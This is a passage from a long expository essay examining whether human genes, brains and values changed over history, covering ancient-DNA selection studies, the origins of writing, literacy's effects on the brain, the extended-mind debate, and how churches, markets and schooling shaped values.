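A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a score is much less than a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in test results, because the score predicts results poorly. Suppose that it explains 10% of the variance in test results, variance being the square of the standard deviation. This is an assumption for the sake of the calculation. The correlation between score and result is then the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predicted change is

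0.74 × 0.32 × 15 ≈ 3.5 IQ points

A person with the average polygenic score of ten thousand years ago would be at about the 23rd percentile of polygenic scores today, but their predicted test result would be at about the 41st percentile. In section one's terms, a child from that period raised in a modern city would do slightly worse on average, but the difference would be too small to notice when meeting one.

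The result depends on the assumed 10%. If the score explained 5% of the variance, the result would be 2.5 points, and at 20% it would be 5. The true figure could also be lower because the score partly reflects the influence of parents or remaining population structure. Scores rely on markers near the causal variants, and recombination over thousands of years has changed which markers are inherited with which variants, so effects measured today may not apply to ancient genomes. A variant that helps someone in a modern school may also have given an ancient herder no benefit.

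The actual genetic change could be larger, perhaps by a good deal, because today's scores miss most of the relevant variants. If selection really favoured whatever the tests measure, it would also have changed how common the missing variants are, and the total change would exceed what the score predicts.

### Doubts about the findings

Akbari and colleagues stress that intelligence tests and household income did not exist in the Bronze Age, so selection must have acted on something else, which they could not identify. Variants associated with more schooling today also tend to accompany less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes. Selection on metabolism could therefore have raised the genetic score for schooling even if a better memory gave no advantage. The group also split schooling into a component that ability tests capture and one that they do not. Scores for both rose, with no significant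 difference between them.

Hawks, who welcomed the paper as confirmation of his 2007 argument, criticised its assumption that selection on each variant kept a constant strength. Selection sometimes reversed, and a method designed to detect a steady trend can miss such cases. For example, one variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis climbed in frequency from almost nothing to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to 3%. This objection mostly implies that the group found too few loci.

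An independent study, *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026), gives more reason for caution. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson analysed 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found 31 signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe. They attribute most of the difference between their count and those of other studies to the choice of threshold, and agree that many weakly selected variants probably exist. But they consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify these variants, and the scores for brain-related traits depend on them.

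The two groups also disagree about waist-to-hip ratio. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for it fell by 0.76 standard deviations. Colbran and colleagues found strong selection against change in the trait among women, including in Europe. Their test counts variants and ignores the size of each variant's effect, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone resolves the conflict, the direction of the trend in schooling and test scores is more believable than its size.

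Most of this evidence comes from Europe and its neighbours, but the claim that brains stayed the same is about everyone. Hawks reports that Alison Barton and others in Reich's group applied the same method to 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia and found 40 variants under selection and a broadly similar pattern. Heat destroys DNA, so comparable evidence from Africa will be hard to get.

### The premise of unchanged genes

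Gould's statement that people have not changed biologically in 40,000 years is false. Genes for immunity, skin colour and digestion changed a good deal after farming began. Genes that affect the brain probably changed too, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. The second premise of the argument about power and goals therefore needs to be weaker, for example that inherited changes in the brain were too small to explain much of the rise in power.

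Over thousands of years, the tools and ways of living that gave people more power also changed them genetically, as stone tools had done long before. A variant for digesting milk in adulthood spread among Europeans because they kept dairy animals, and crowded villages exposed people to new infections.

Selection could also have affected what people want. The polygenic scores for smoking and schizophrenia fell, and the part of the schooling score unrelated to test ability rose, which suggests that selection may have affected temperament as well as ability. This is weak evidence of a change in values, because no polygenic score measures goals, and people could still care about the same things after a small shift in temperament.

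The most dramatic gains, however, came too recently for genetic change to explain them. The price of light fell by a far larger factor after 1800 than in all the time before. The genetic scores that predict schooling and test performance had largely stopped rising by 2,000 years ago. Only about eight generations have passed since 1800, enough for selection of typical strength to raise a variant's frequency from 10% to about 10.3%. Even the twentieth-century rise in test scores was far larger than any plausible genetic change could explain.

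In Iceland, the genetic trend reversed over the last century. Akbari and colleagues note that selection there reduced the genetic score for years of schooling. Over the same period, Icelanders gained cars, antibiotics and computers.

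## Writing, from about 3300 BCE, and what learning to read does to the brain

Writing is about 5,300 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a part of the brain specially for reading. In that respect it fits the usual view that people gained power through tools and institutions, without changes to their brains. But learning to read takes months or years, and the effects are visible in brain scans.

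### From clay tokens to tablets

People in western Asia counted goods with small clay tokens for thousands of years before anyone wrote. Dahl's *The Early Development of the Cuneiform Writing System, and Its Regional Adaptation* describes how administrators turned these tokens into writing. They first sealed tokens inside hollow clay balls to make a permanent record of a transaction. Later they pressed marks matching the tokens into the outside of the ball, and eventually they stopped using tokens and made the marks on flat tablets. These tablets recorded only quantities, so a reader had to know already what the numbers referred to. Around 3300 BCE, scribes in the city of Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, began adding a sign or two for what they were counting. Their sign for a ration combined a human head with a bowl.

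Almost 5,000 texts from Uruk survive. Most deal with the supply and distribution of food, and none mentions the construction of the city's famous monuments. The early signs could record how much food people had issued, but they recorded little or no speech. The first signs that certainly stand for syllables appeared several centuries later, in the city of Ur, between about 2900 and 2700 BCE.

Jean-Jacques Glassner has argued that writing came from divination, because bookkeepers would never have needed signs for abstract ideas. Dahl answers that the oldest known divination texts are about 1,500 years younger than the Uruk tablets, which seems a serious problem for Glassner. Uruk had lost its outposts abroad by the time its scribes added signs for goods, and Dahl suggests, more speculatively, that they may have been trying to manage shortages. He admits that this is hard to prove.

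A society can lose writing, as it can lose other difficult skills. Scribes in Iran adapted signs and number systems from Uruk into a script now called proto-Elamite, which soon died out. Scribes at Uruk had compiled long standard lists of words, which probably helped keep their signs uniform. The Iranian scribes seem to have had almost no such lists, and one explanation for the script's disappearance is that it became too irregular to maintain. Another is that people rejected writing.

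### Memory on clay and paper

An Uruk scribe wrote the entries on the front of a tablet and the total on the back. Anyone who could read the signs could check the total by adding up the entries, even an official who had never met the scribe. A storekeeper might remember every delivery correctly, but nobody else can search that memory for mistakes, and it is lost when the storekeeper dies.

Writing also stores the intermediate results of a calculation while a person works on the rest. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 mentally, for example, can split the problem into four easier products and keep a running total.

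| Step | Result | Numbers to remember afterwards | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 80 | 3,200 | 47, 86, 3,200 | 3 |
| 7 × 80 | 560 | 47, 6, 3,200, 560 | 4 |
| 3,200 + 560 | 3,760 | 47, 6, 3,760 | 3 |
| 40 × 6 | 240 | 7, 6, 3,760, 240 | 4 |
| 3,760 + 240 | 4,000 | 7, 6, 4,000 | 3 |
| 7 × 6 | 42 | 4,000, 42 | 2 |
| 4,000 + 42 | 4,042 | 4,042 | 1 |

On paper, the same person multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, then by 80 to get 3,760, and adds the two. They only have to remember one carried digit at a time, such as the 4 from 7 × 6 = 42, and they can write that down too. Paper helps more with longer numbers, because multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 small products but the carried number is still a single digit.

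Printing made texts much cheaper to copy. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in the German city of Mainz by the 1450s. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had not grown faster beforehand, but between 1500 and 1600 their populations grew by at least 35 percentage points more.

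Printers might have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar tried to rule this out by using distance from Mainz. The first printers kept their methods secret and tended to set up near where they had trained, so cities close to Mainz were more likely to get a press for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. This makes a causal effect plausible, though a city's location can affect its growth in other ways. People who could already read did not have to learn anything new to benefit from a press, so printing is closer to pure amplification than literacy is. Printed sermons and pamphlets may also have changed what their readers valued.

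### Do readers think differently?

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied villagers in Central Asia, mostly in Uzbekistan, in 1931 and 1932, while the government was forcing farmers into collectives and opening literacy classes. His book *Cognitive Development*, published in English in 1976, describes a task in which he showed people a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which did not belong. People with some education tended to remove the log, because the others are tools. Many villagers who could not read would not remove anything, because a saw and a hatchet are useless without wood.

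Luria also told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Some villagers replied that they had never been there and did not talk about things they had not seen. People with even a little schooling usually answered "white".

Luria took this as evidence that literacy and collective work had changed how people reasoned. But a man who says that he can speak only about what he has seen, and has not seen Novaya Zemlya, is reasoning well. He refuses to accept a stranger's premise, and schools teach people to accept premises for the sake of argument. Luria's educated villagers also differed from the others in more than literacy. They had attended school, and many had helped plan a collective farm.

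In the 1970s the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia to separate the effects of reading from those of school. The Vai have their own script, which they learn at home from friends and relatives and use for letters and accounts. Some Vai also learned Arabic in Qur'anic classes, and others learned English at school. This let Scribner and Cole compare people who had learned to read without going to school with people who could not read.

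*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that knowing the Vai script did not generally make people better at sorting objects or solving logic problems. Schooling made more difference, most consistently to how well people could explain their answers. Reading improved some narrower skills. Vai readers, who wrote letters to people elsewhere, gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who did not know it. People who had memorised the Qur'an were better at learning a list that grew by one word at a time, much as they had learned its verses.

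These findings count against the idea that literacy by itself produces abstract thought. Using a script seems mostly to train the abilities people use it for. Schooling has broader effects, including on test scores.

### Scans of people who cannot read

In the mid-twentieth century, families in southern Portugal often kept an older daughter at home to help with housework while her younger siblings went to school. Some women therefore never learned to read for reasons unrelated to ability, and they lived among women who could, sometimes in the same family. In *The illiterate brain*, Castro-Caldas, Petersson and colleagues (1998) scanned women from this population with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow, while they repeated words aloud.

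Women who could read and women who could not did equally well on real words and used similar areas of the brain. The women who could not read had more trouble repeating made-up words, and different areas were active when they tried. Learning an alphabet teaches people to notice the separate sounds in a word, which probably helps when the word has no meaning.

The sample was only six women who could read and six who could not, according to Petersson, Silva and colleagues in *Literacy*. The researchers tested another 16 women on memory for pairs of words. When the words in a pair sounded alike, readers recalled 60% and non-readers 25%. In a third group, of 48 people, readers had more white matter (the brain's long-distance wiring) in regions that include part of the bundle joining the brain's two halves. They found no such difference in grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. But all the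 readers had been to school, usually for four years, so schooling rather than reading could explain any of these differences.

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues addressed this problem by including people who had learned to read as adults without attending school. They scanned 63 people in Portugal and Brazil with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children.

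The better people read, the more strongly writing activated a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain, called the *visual word form area*. Reading skill accounted for nearly half of the variation between people in this response. Speech also activated one sound-processing region about twice as much in readers as in non-readers. Nearly all these effects appeared in the people who had learned to read as adults, so childhood schooling cannot explain them all.

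Scanning people before and after teaching them to read would give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, did this in two villages near Lucknow in northern India. A teacher gave 21 Hindi-speaking adults six months of lessons, while nine others received none. The learners' average score on a letter test rose from about 10 to 34, and the number of words they could read from about one to seven. The other group did not improve.

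The researchers scanned people at rest and measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. In the learners, deep structures that help direct eye movements and attention became more closely linked with the visual cortex. The links strengthened more in people who learned more.

Dropouts seriously weaken the study. The taught group shrank from 28 people to 21 and the untaught group from 23 to nine, mostly because people did not complete the scans. If the 14 who left the untaught group differed from the nine who stayed, the comparison could be misleading. The untaught group also had no alternative training, so practice with any intricate set of symbols might have had the same effect.

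*Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports that men with zero to four years of schooling and men with at least eight had the same number of neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A separate scanning study found more grey matter in people who had learned to read as adults, but new connections between existing cells could explain the difference, so neither study suggests that reading adds brain cells.

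### Recycled cortex

If no part of the brain evolved for reading, reading must use parts that evolved for other purposes. Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen called this *neuronal recycling*. In their account, a new cultural skill uses cortex (the brain's outer layer) whose existing function is close to what the skill needs and that is still flexible enough to change. The visual word form area is in roughly the same place whichever script a person reads, and it lies among regions that recognise faces, objects and places.

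Research on monkeys offers some support for this idea. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, researchers recorded from neurons in the corresponding brain region of monkeys that had not been trained on letters. The neurons' signals already carried information that could help tell strings of letters apart.

If reading recycles cortex, it might make people worse at whatever that cortex did before. Dehaene and colleagues found some sign of this. The visual word form area responded less to faces in people who could read than in people from similar backgrounds who could not, most clearly in those who had learned as children. But the effect was modest. The places that responded most to faces were as responsive in readers as in non-readers, and only the cortex some distance around them responded less in readers.

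In India, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues found no such loss in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019). They used fMRI to scan more than ninety people, from complete non-readers to skilled readers (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019). Literacy strengthened early visual responses to images other than text, and the areas responding to faces, houses and tools did not shrink. Text and faces also produced more similar patterns of activity in readers, so the two seem to share cortex.

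Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. The patches of cortex that came to respond to words had previously responded weakly to pictures of tools, and they kept that old preference as their response to words grew. The sample is small, but the results suggest that reading mostly uses cortex that had not yet specialised.

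*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 48 five-year-olds had two weeks of lessons in either letters or spoken language. The teaching changed how the children's visual cortex responded to images, but children whose response to words increased did not show a smaller response to faces or cars. But two weeks is very short, and the lessons did not produce a region that clearly preferred words. In a longer study of schoolchildren, which Yeatman and colleagues cite, areas that responded to limbs shrank as areas that responded to words grew.

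A change in a scan also need not affect what people can do. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* describes tests on 97 people from the same social background, some of whom could not read. Those who had learned to read were better at recognising objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general ability and familiarity with tests.

The best evidence that learning to read has a drawback involves mirror images. The visual system ordinarily treats mirror images of an object as equivalent, such as a cup with its handle pointing left or right. Readers have to break this habit to tell *b* from *d*. Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014), in *A cultural side effect*, found that distinguishing mirror images interferes with judging whether two pictures show the same object when one is mirrored. According to *Let's face it*, readers may also see faces and houses less as wholes and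 more as collections of parts, which can help or hinder depending on the task. These drawbacks are small. The editorial *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* notes that a large study of children found no effect of learning to read on general tests of visual skill.

The evidence that brains stayed the same is mixed. Readers and non-readers may have equivalent genes and the same general anatomy, but their brains respond differently to print and to speech. Writing therefore gave people power partly by changing the brain of each person who learned it, and this change had to happen again in every generation.

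### Abilities that people learn from each other

People have to learn to read, but reading becomes so automatic that a literate adult cannot look at a familiar word without understanding it. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much else that seems natural in the human mind is also learned, and that children acquire imitation, the ability to work out what others are thinking, and even language largely through culture. She thinks genes contribute a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the general learning abilities other animals have, while other people provide the training that turns these into specialised skills.

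If Heyes is right, even the toddlers who outperformed chimpanzees on social tasks did so partly because of what they had been taught. By age two and a half, they had spent thousands of hours with adults who imitated them, pointed at things and talked to them. Cultural change could then alter how people think, as well as what they know, without changing their genes.

Reading is Heyes's best case because everyone agrees that it is learned. Language is a harder case because children everywhere learn to speak without lessons, at about the same ages, while whole societies have gone without writing. Her critics take this as a sign that genes prepare children for language much more specifically than she allows. She can answer that all children grow up among people who talk, so a skill can be universal without being innate. The question is hard to settle because it would be unethical to raise children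 without social contact. The claim about reading does not depend on the rest of her theory.

### Otto's notebook

Learning to read changes the brain. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some things outside the head can also be part of the mind. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too.

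Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They do not extend this to every written record. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

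Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the main objection, most fully in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They argue that something can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. They also point out that human memory behaves in ways a notebook does not. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while every line of a notebook is equally legible.

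Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never relied on the connection alone. They argue that the notebook explains Otto's behaviour in the same way as memory explains Inga's. That is true if one describes memory loosely, as stored information that guides action, but false in the detail that interests a psychologist. I see no experiment that could decide which description defines a mind, since both sides can agree on every fact about Otto.

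Whether writing left people with the same mind and better tools is therefore partly a matter of definition. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a person who relies on a notebook has a larger mind, and some of what looks like amplification is growth of the mind. But this applies to only a small part of what writing did. The Uruk accounts, which an official might read once to check a stranger's arithmetic, would fail their conditions for being part of a mind, and so would most library books. The definition also doesn't affect Otto's goal of seeing the exhibition.

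## Churches and markets: how institutions changed what people value

A notebook like Otto's doesn't change its owner's goals. Churches and schools openly try to change what people want, and markets may change it without anyone intending to. If some of the institutions that made people powerful also changed their values, human history is a weaker example of an agent gaining power while keeping its goals.

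### The case for constant tastes

The strongest defence of the idea that values stayed the same comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, because they thought that attributing them to tastes meant giving up on an explanation. They defined prices and incomes broadly, so that the price of an activity includes the extra time and effort it takes someone with little skill.

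Their method depends on describing what people want in general terms. In their model a household does not want records or concert tickets for themselves. It combines goods, time and skill to produce something it does want, such as the enjoyment of music:

*M* = *f*(*t*, *S*)

Here *M* is the amount of enjoyment, *t* is the time spent listening, and *S* is skill at listening, which grows with practice. Suppose an hour of music gives a novice one unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener four. The novice then needs 60 minutes to get one unit, and the experienced listener needs 15. The experienced listener enjoys more music for the same reason that people use more light when it is cheap, even if both listeners value a unit of enjoyment equally.

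The model also covers heroin, but in reverse. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria later, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the user cuts back on euphoria only slightly in response, they take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. The model doesn't require the drug to change the user's tastes.

Someone who thinks people's values stay constant could explain history in the same way. A medieval villager who spent Sunday in church and a descendant who spends it shopping may both want company and comfort, and differ only in what they must give up to get them.

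Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could directly prove their thesis that tastes stay constant, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained. That makes it weak support for a claim about history, because anyone can hold tastes constant in a model by adding a hidden skill or cost that accounts for whatever changed. For example, if we say a religious convert has only gained "religious capital", then "taste" just means whatever conversion doesn't change.

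It is easier to check whether people's tastes differ much at a given moment. An experimental paper that borrows the old title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), found that people differ considerably in competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk. Confidence is arguably a belief about oneself, but attitudes to risk are close to what most people mean by a taste.

### How an institution could change preferences

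Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and personalities. He counted as a preference any lasting reason for behaviour, including moral commitments and habits. He described five ways in which an institution might change them:

- People may see the same options differently when a market presents them.
- Payment may weaken the satisfaction of doing something for its own sake.
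- An institution decides who meets whom and how often, which affects whether a reputation for honesty is worth having.
- Work trains habits of mind that people carry into the rest of their lives.
- Institutions affect how parents raise children and whom the children copy.

Bowles also distinguished a changed preference from a changed incentive by testing whether the preference explains behaviour outside the situation that produced it. A shopkeeper who gives fair weight only because inspectors visit will cheat when the visits stop. If years of fair dealing have also made the shopkeeper honest with neighbours, a preference has changed.

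Bowles had limited evidence in 1998. He cited an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, who gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and found changes in seemingly unrelated attitudes, including values about the individual and society. An experiment that short cannot show that the changes lasted. Bowles conceded that few of his five effects had evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

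Diplomats' parking in New York illustrates both views. Until 2002 the city could not make diplomats pay parking fines, so all of them could park illegally without penalty. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel showed that diplomats from more corrupt countries nevertheless ran up far more unpaid tickets. The diplomats had brought norms from home, as Bowles would expect. Then the city gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid tickets fell by almost 98%, as Stigler and Becker would expect.

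### The Church and the family

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the medieval Western Church's marriage rules had made Europeans more individualistic and more willing to trust strangers. The Western Church was the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism. The researchers included Henrich, who devised the model of skill loss in Tasmania.

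The researchers argue that farming encouraged clans and large extended families. Marriages between cousins tied the same families together in each generation. People who depend on such a network benefit from being loyal and obedient to relatives and have less reason to be fair to outsiders. From late antiquity the Church began forbidding marriages between relatives, and early in the second millennium it extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy and legal adoption, so many families died out for lack of an heir, and it often required newly married couples to set up their own homes. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small, independent households. People without a clan had to cooperate with strangers, and the researchers argue that their psychology adapted.

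There are no medieval surveys of trust, so the researchers compared present-day places. They calculated how long each country, and each of 440 European regions, had spent under the medieval Church. They measured the strength of kin groups partly from anthropologists' descriptions of 1,291 populations, dating on average from around 1900. Their 24 measures of values and behaviour included survey answers, laboratory games and the unpaid parking tickets. Countries that had spent more centuries under the Western Church scored higher on a combined scale of individualism and fairness to strangers, with a correlation of 0.63. The Eastern Church never banned cousin marriage as broadly, and time spent under that Church was much more weakly related to these traits.

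| What the researchers compared | Difference they found |
|---|---|
| Countries with 500 more years under the Western Church | 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on measures such as attachment to tradition and trust in outsiders |
| Italian provinces with the most cousin marriage and with almost none | use of cheques rises from under 30% to over 60% |
| The same provinces | share of wealth held in cash falls from about 40% to under 15% |
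| Italian provinces where cousin marriage is twice as common | about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, where the average is 28 |
| Children of immigrants whose mothers' countries had 1,000 more years under the Church | 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations on four survey measures |

The immigrants' children are the most useful group for testing whether values themselves changed. They grew up in the same European countries, under the same laws, but their attitudes still varied with the history of their mothers' countries. Because these values persisted in a new setting, they pass Bowles's test.

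Schulz (2022) argued in *Kin Networks and Institutional Development* that the Church's marriage rules also helped participatory government emerge by dissolving clans. If so, the same rules changed what Europeans valued and helped them build new institutions. His co-author Jonathan Beauchamp denied that weaker kin groups were better, and pointed out in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that tight families provide a financial safety net.

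### Did the Church do it?

Schulz and colleagues acknowledged that history offers no decisive natural experiment, and their critics have focused on the causal claim. In 2020, the historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall objected in the American Historical Association's magazine that the early medieval Church had no power to impose such rules. They saw no evidence that ordinary people obeyed the rules, and nobles seem to have kept marrying their relatives. Cousin marriage was also very common in Europe between 1750 and 1850, during the Industrial Revolution, which is odd if it made people less individualistic.

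*Historians, Fear Not the Psychologists*, from The Scholar's Stage, replied that Schulz and colleagues had only tested a theory that the historian Michael Mitterauer and the anthropologists Emmanuel Todd and Alan MacFarlane had already developed. This fairly answers the complaint that outsiders had invented their own history, but it does not supply the missing evidence about ordinary people.

In *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce*, Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues (2026) used ancient DNA to reconstruct family trees from village cemeteries in southern Germany. They found 68 couples who probably had children only with each other, and five people who had children with more than one partner. No couple were second cousins or closer relatives, although each village had only about 70 people per generation. Most of these villagers lived in the sixth century,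 long before the Church extended its ban on cousin marriage to sixth cousins. The researchers concluded that Christianity had reinforced customs already common in the pre-Christian Roman West. Their evidence comes from one frontier region, and other parts of Europe may have differed.

DNA evidence also casts doubt on the idea that cousin marriage was the usual starting point. A child of cousins inherits some identical stretches of DNA from both parents. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, found long stretches of this kind in 3% of 1,785 ancient people from the past 45,000 years and in 9.1% of a present-day sample. In the Levant, 2 of 28 ancient people had them, compared with 30 of 102 living people. These samples do not represent whole populations, and the method misses most children of second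 cousins. Still, frequent marriage between first cousins seems to be fairly recent in some of the places where it is now common.

Todd's theory of family history would explain this. He argued that the small nuclear family is the original human form, and that larger, more tightly knit families spread outwards from the early centres of farming. *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, by le Bris and Gay, used data from Schulz and colleagues to test whether distance from those centres predicts how strong kin groups are. Distance was a better predictor than exposure to the Church, which added nothing significant once distance was taken into account. The results for values were closer. Across countries, Church exposure predicted six of ten psychological traits and distance predicted four, but distance did better among the children of immigrants.

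If Todd is right, western Europeans kept an old family system that other societies gave up. Some of the values that go with it could then be very old too, which would support the case that values stayed the same, at least in western Europe.

Passmore and Watts argued in *WEIRD People and The Western Church* that countries with a shared cultural ancestry are not independent pieces of evidence, because they tend to resemble each other in many ways. When they adjusted for shared ancestry using a family tree of languages, the estimated weakening of kin groups per century under the Western Church shrank from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.10. Over 500 years, the difference would be 0.3 standard deviations instead of 1.15. They also pointed out that the measure of exposure counts only the years in which rulers applied the marriage rules. Rulers may have been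 more willing to apply them where kin groups were already weak. The language tree was rough, built from 40 concepts in each language, and they called for further models.

The Church probably did less than Schulz and colleagues proposed, and may mostly have strengthened existing habits. The link between family organisation and values has held up better, and le Bris and Gay accept it. How to measure those values is in some doubt. The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes argued in a commentary published with Henrich (2022), *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, that the ideas of trust and fairness in such comparisons come from one Western intellectual tradition. He also criticised Henrich's book on the subject for barely discussing slavery and colonialism, which helped make Western countries rich.

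### What markets do to morals

Montesquieu thought commerce made people gentler, while Marx and Engels thought it reduced human ties to cash payment. Some evidence supports each effect.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd, Bowles and colleagues, 2001) reports how people in fifteen small-scale societies played the *ultimatum game*. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. If not, neither gets anything. Two purely selfish players would settle on a tiny offer. The Machiguenga, who farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26% on average and almost never refused an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who must cooperate in large crews, offered 58% on average. Groups that traded more, and whose work depended more on cooperation, tended to make higher offers.

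In a second round of games (2010), which measured trade by the share of their food that households bought, offers were again fairer where that share was higher. Followers of world religions such as Christianity and Islam also offered more. But people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to start trading, so fairness could be a cause of trade rather than a result.

In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that those with money and trade between communities told more stories about trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone. To test whether trade changed morals, he also compared neighbouring groups and used closeness to old trade routes to isolate differences in trade that people's morals had not caused. He called this causal evidence tentative.

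In Greenland, some villagers earn wages while their neighbours live mainly by hunting and fishing, so researchers can compare people within the same community. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) gave 543 people in 13 villages a chance to break a rule for money. When cheating would hurt a stranger, people who took part in markets were more honest than those who did not. They also treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, whereas people outside the market were more honest towards fellow villagers.

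Laboratory experiments have mostly found the opposite. In *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005), Carpenter found that market competition encouraged opportunism and made participants care less about one another. The best-known study is *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany a choice between taking ten euros and saving the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse, 72% of sellers agreed to a price of ten euros or less, and in a larger market 76% did.

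Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later repeated the experiment and got the same result. When they let people who were deciding alone choose several times, as traders do, the difference disappeared. The difference seems to have come from facing the choice repeatedly, which can weaken people's scruples whether or not they are trading.

Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2023) showed how much such results depend on the design of the experiment. They invited research teams to propose tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally, chose 45 of the designs at random, and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition worsened behaviour by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person who faced competition would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time. The effect varied a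 good deal between designs, so a single experiment could easily have suggested a large harm or none.

The laboratory and field results can both be right. An experiment lasts about an hour and measures how people act inside a market, where it is easy to think that someone else would make the trade anyway, so Falk and Szech's sellers may still have cared about mice. The Greenland study is closer to a test of lasting values, because it compared people with different working lives and tested them away from the market. If it is right, people who trade become fairer to strangers and may lose some of their special loyalty to neighbours.

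### Values taught at school

Richer and more secular parents keep their children at school for longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling cannot show what schooling does to values. Laws that raise the school-leaving age force some children to stay who would otherwise have left, so researchers compare people who were just young enough for a new law to apply with people who were slightly too old.

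Daniel Hungerman used Canadian laws of this kind in *The Effect of Education on Religion* (2014) and found that an extra year of schooling made a person about four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life. Resul Cesur and Naci Mocan studied a 1997 Turkish law that raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight. Women who stayed in school longer because of the law were less likely to call themselves religious, wear a headscarf or vote for Islamic parties. Men showed no clear change. The same law closed the middle grades of Turkey's religious schools, so what children studied may have mattered as much as how long they stayed. In western Europe, Charlotte Cavaille and John Marshall (2019) found that people required to spend an extra year in secondary school were less opposed to immigration.

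Schooling can evidently make people's values more or less liberal, depending on what the school teaches and who runs it. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks province by province. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed students who had used either the old books or the new ones. The new books gave students a more favourable view of China's government and made them more sceptical of free markets, as officials had intended. In Kenya, a randomised scholarship programme for girls made them less accepting of domestic violence but more inclined to see political violence as legitimate.

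### What recurs in every society

Other evidence suggests that what people value is fairly stable. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments on seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, sharing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

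The psychologist Shalom Schwartz found a similar pattern in surveys from dozens of countries. People everywhere seem to organise their values in roughly the same way, so that caring about power tends to conflict with caring about everyone's welfare. Most populations also rank kindness to those close to them near the top and power near the bottom.

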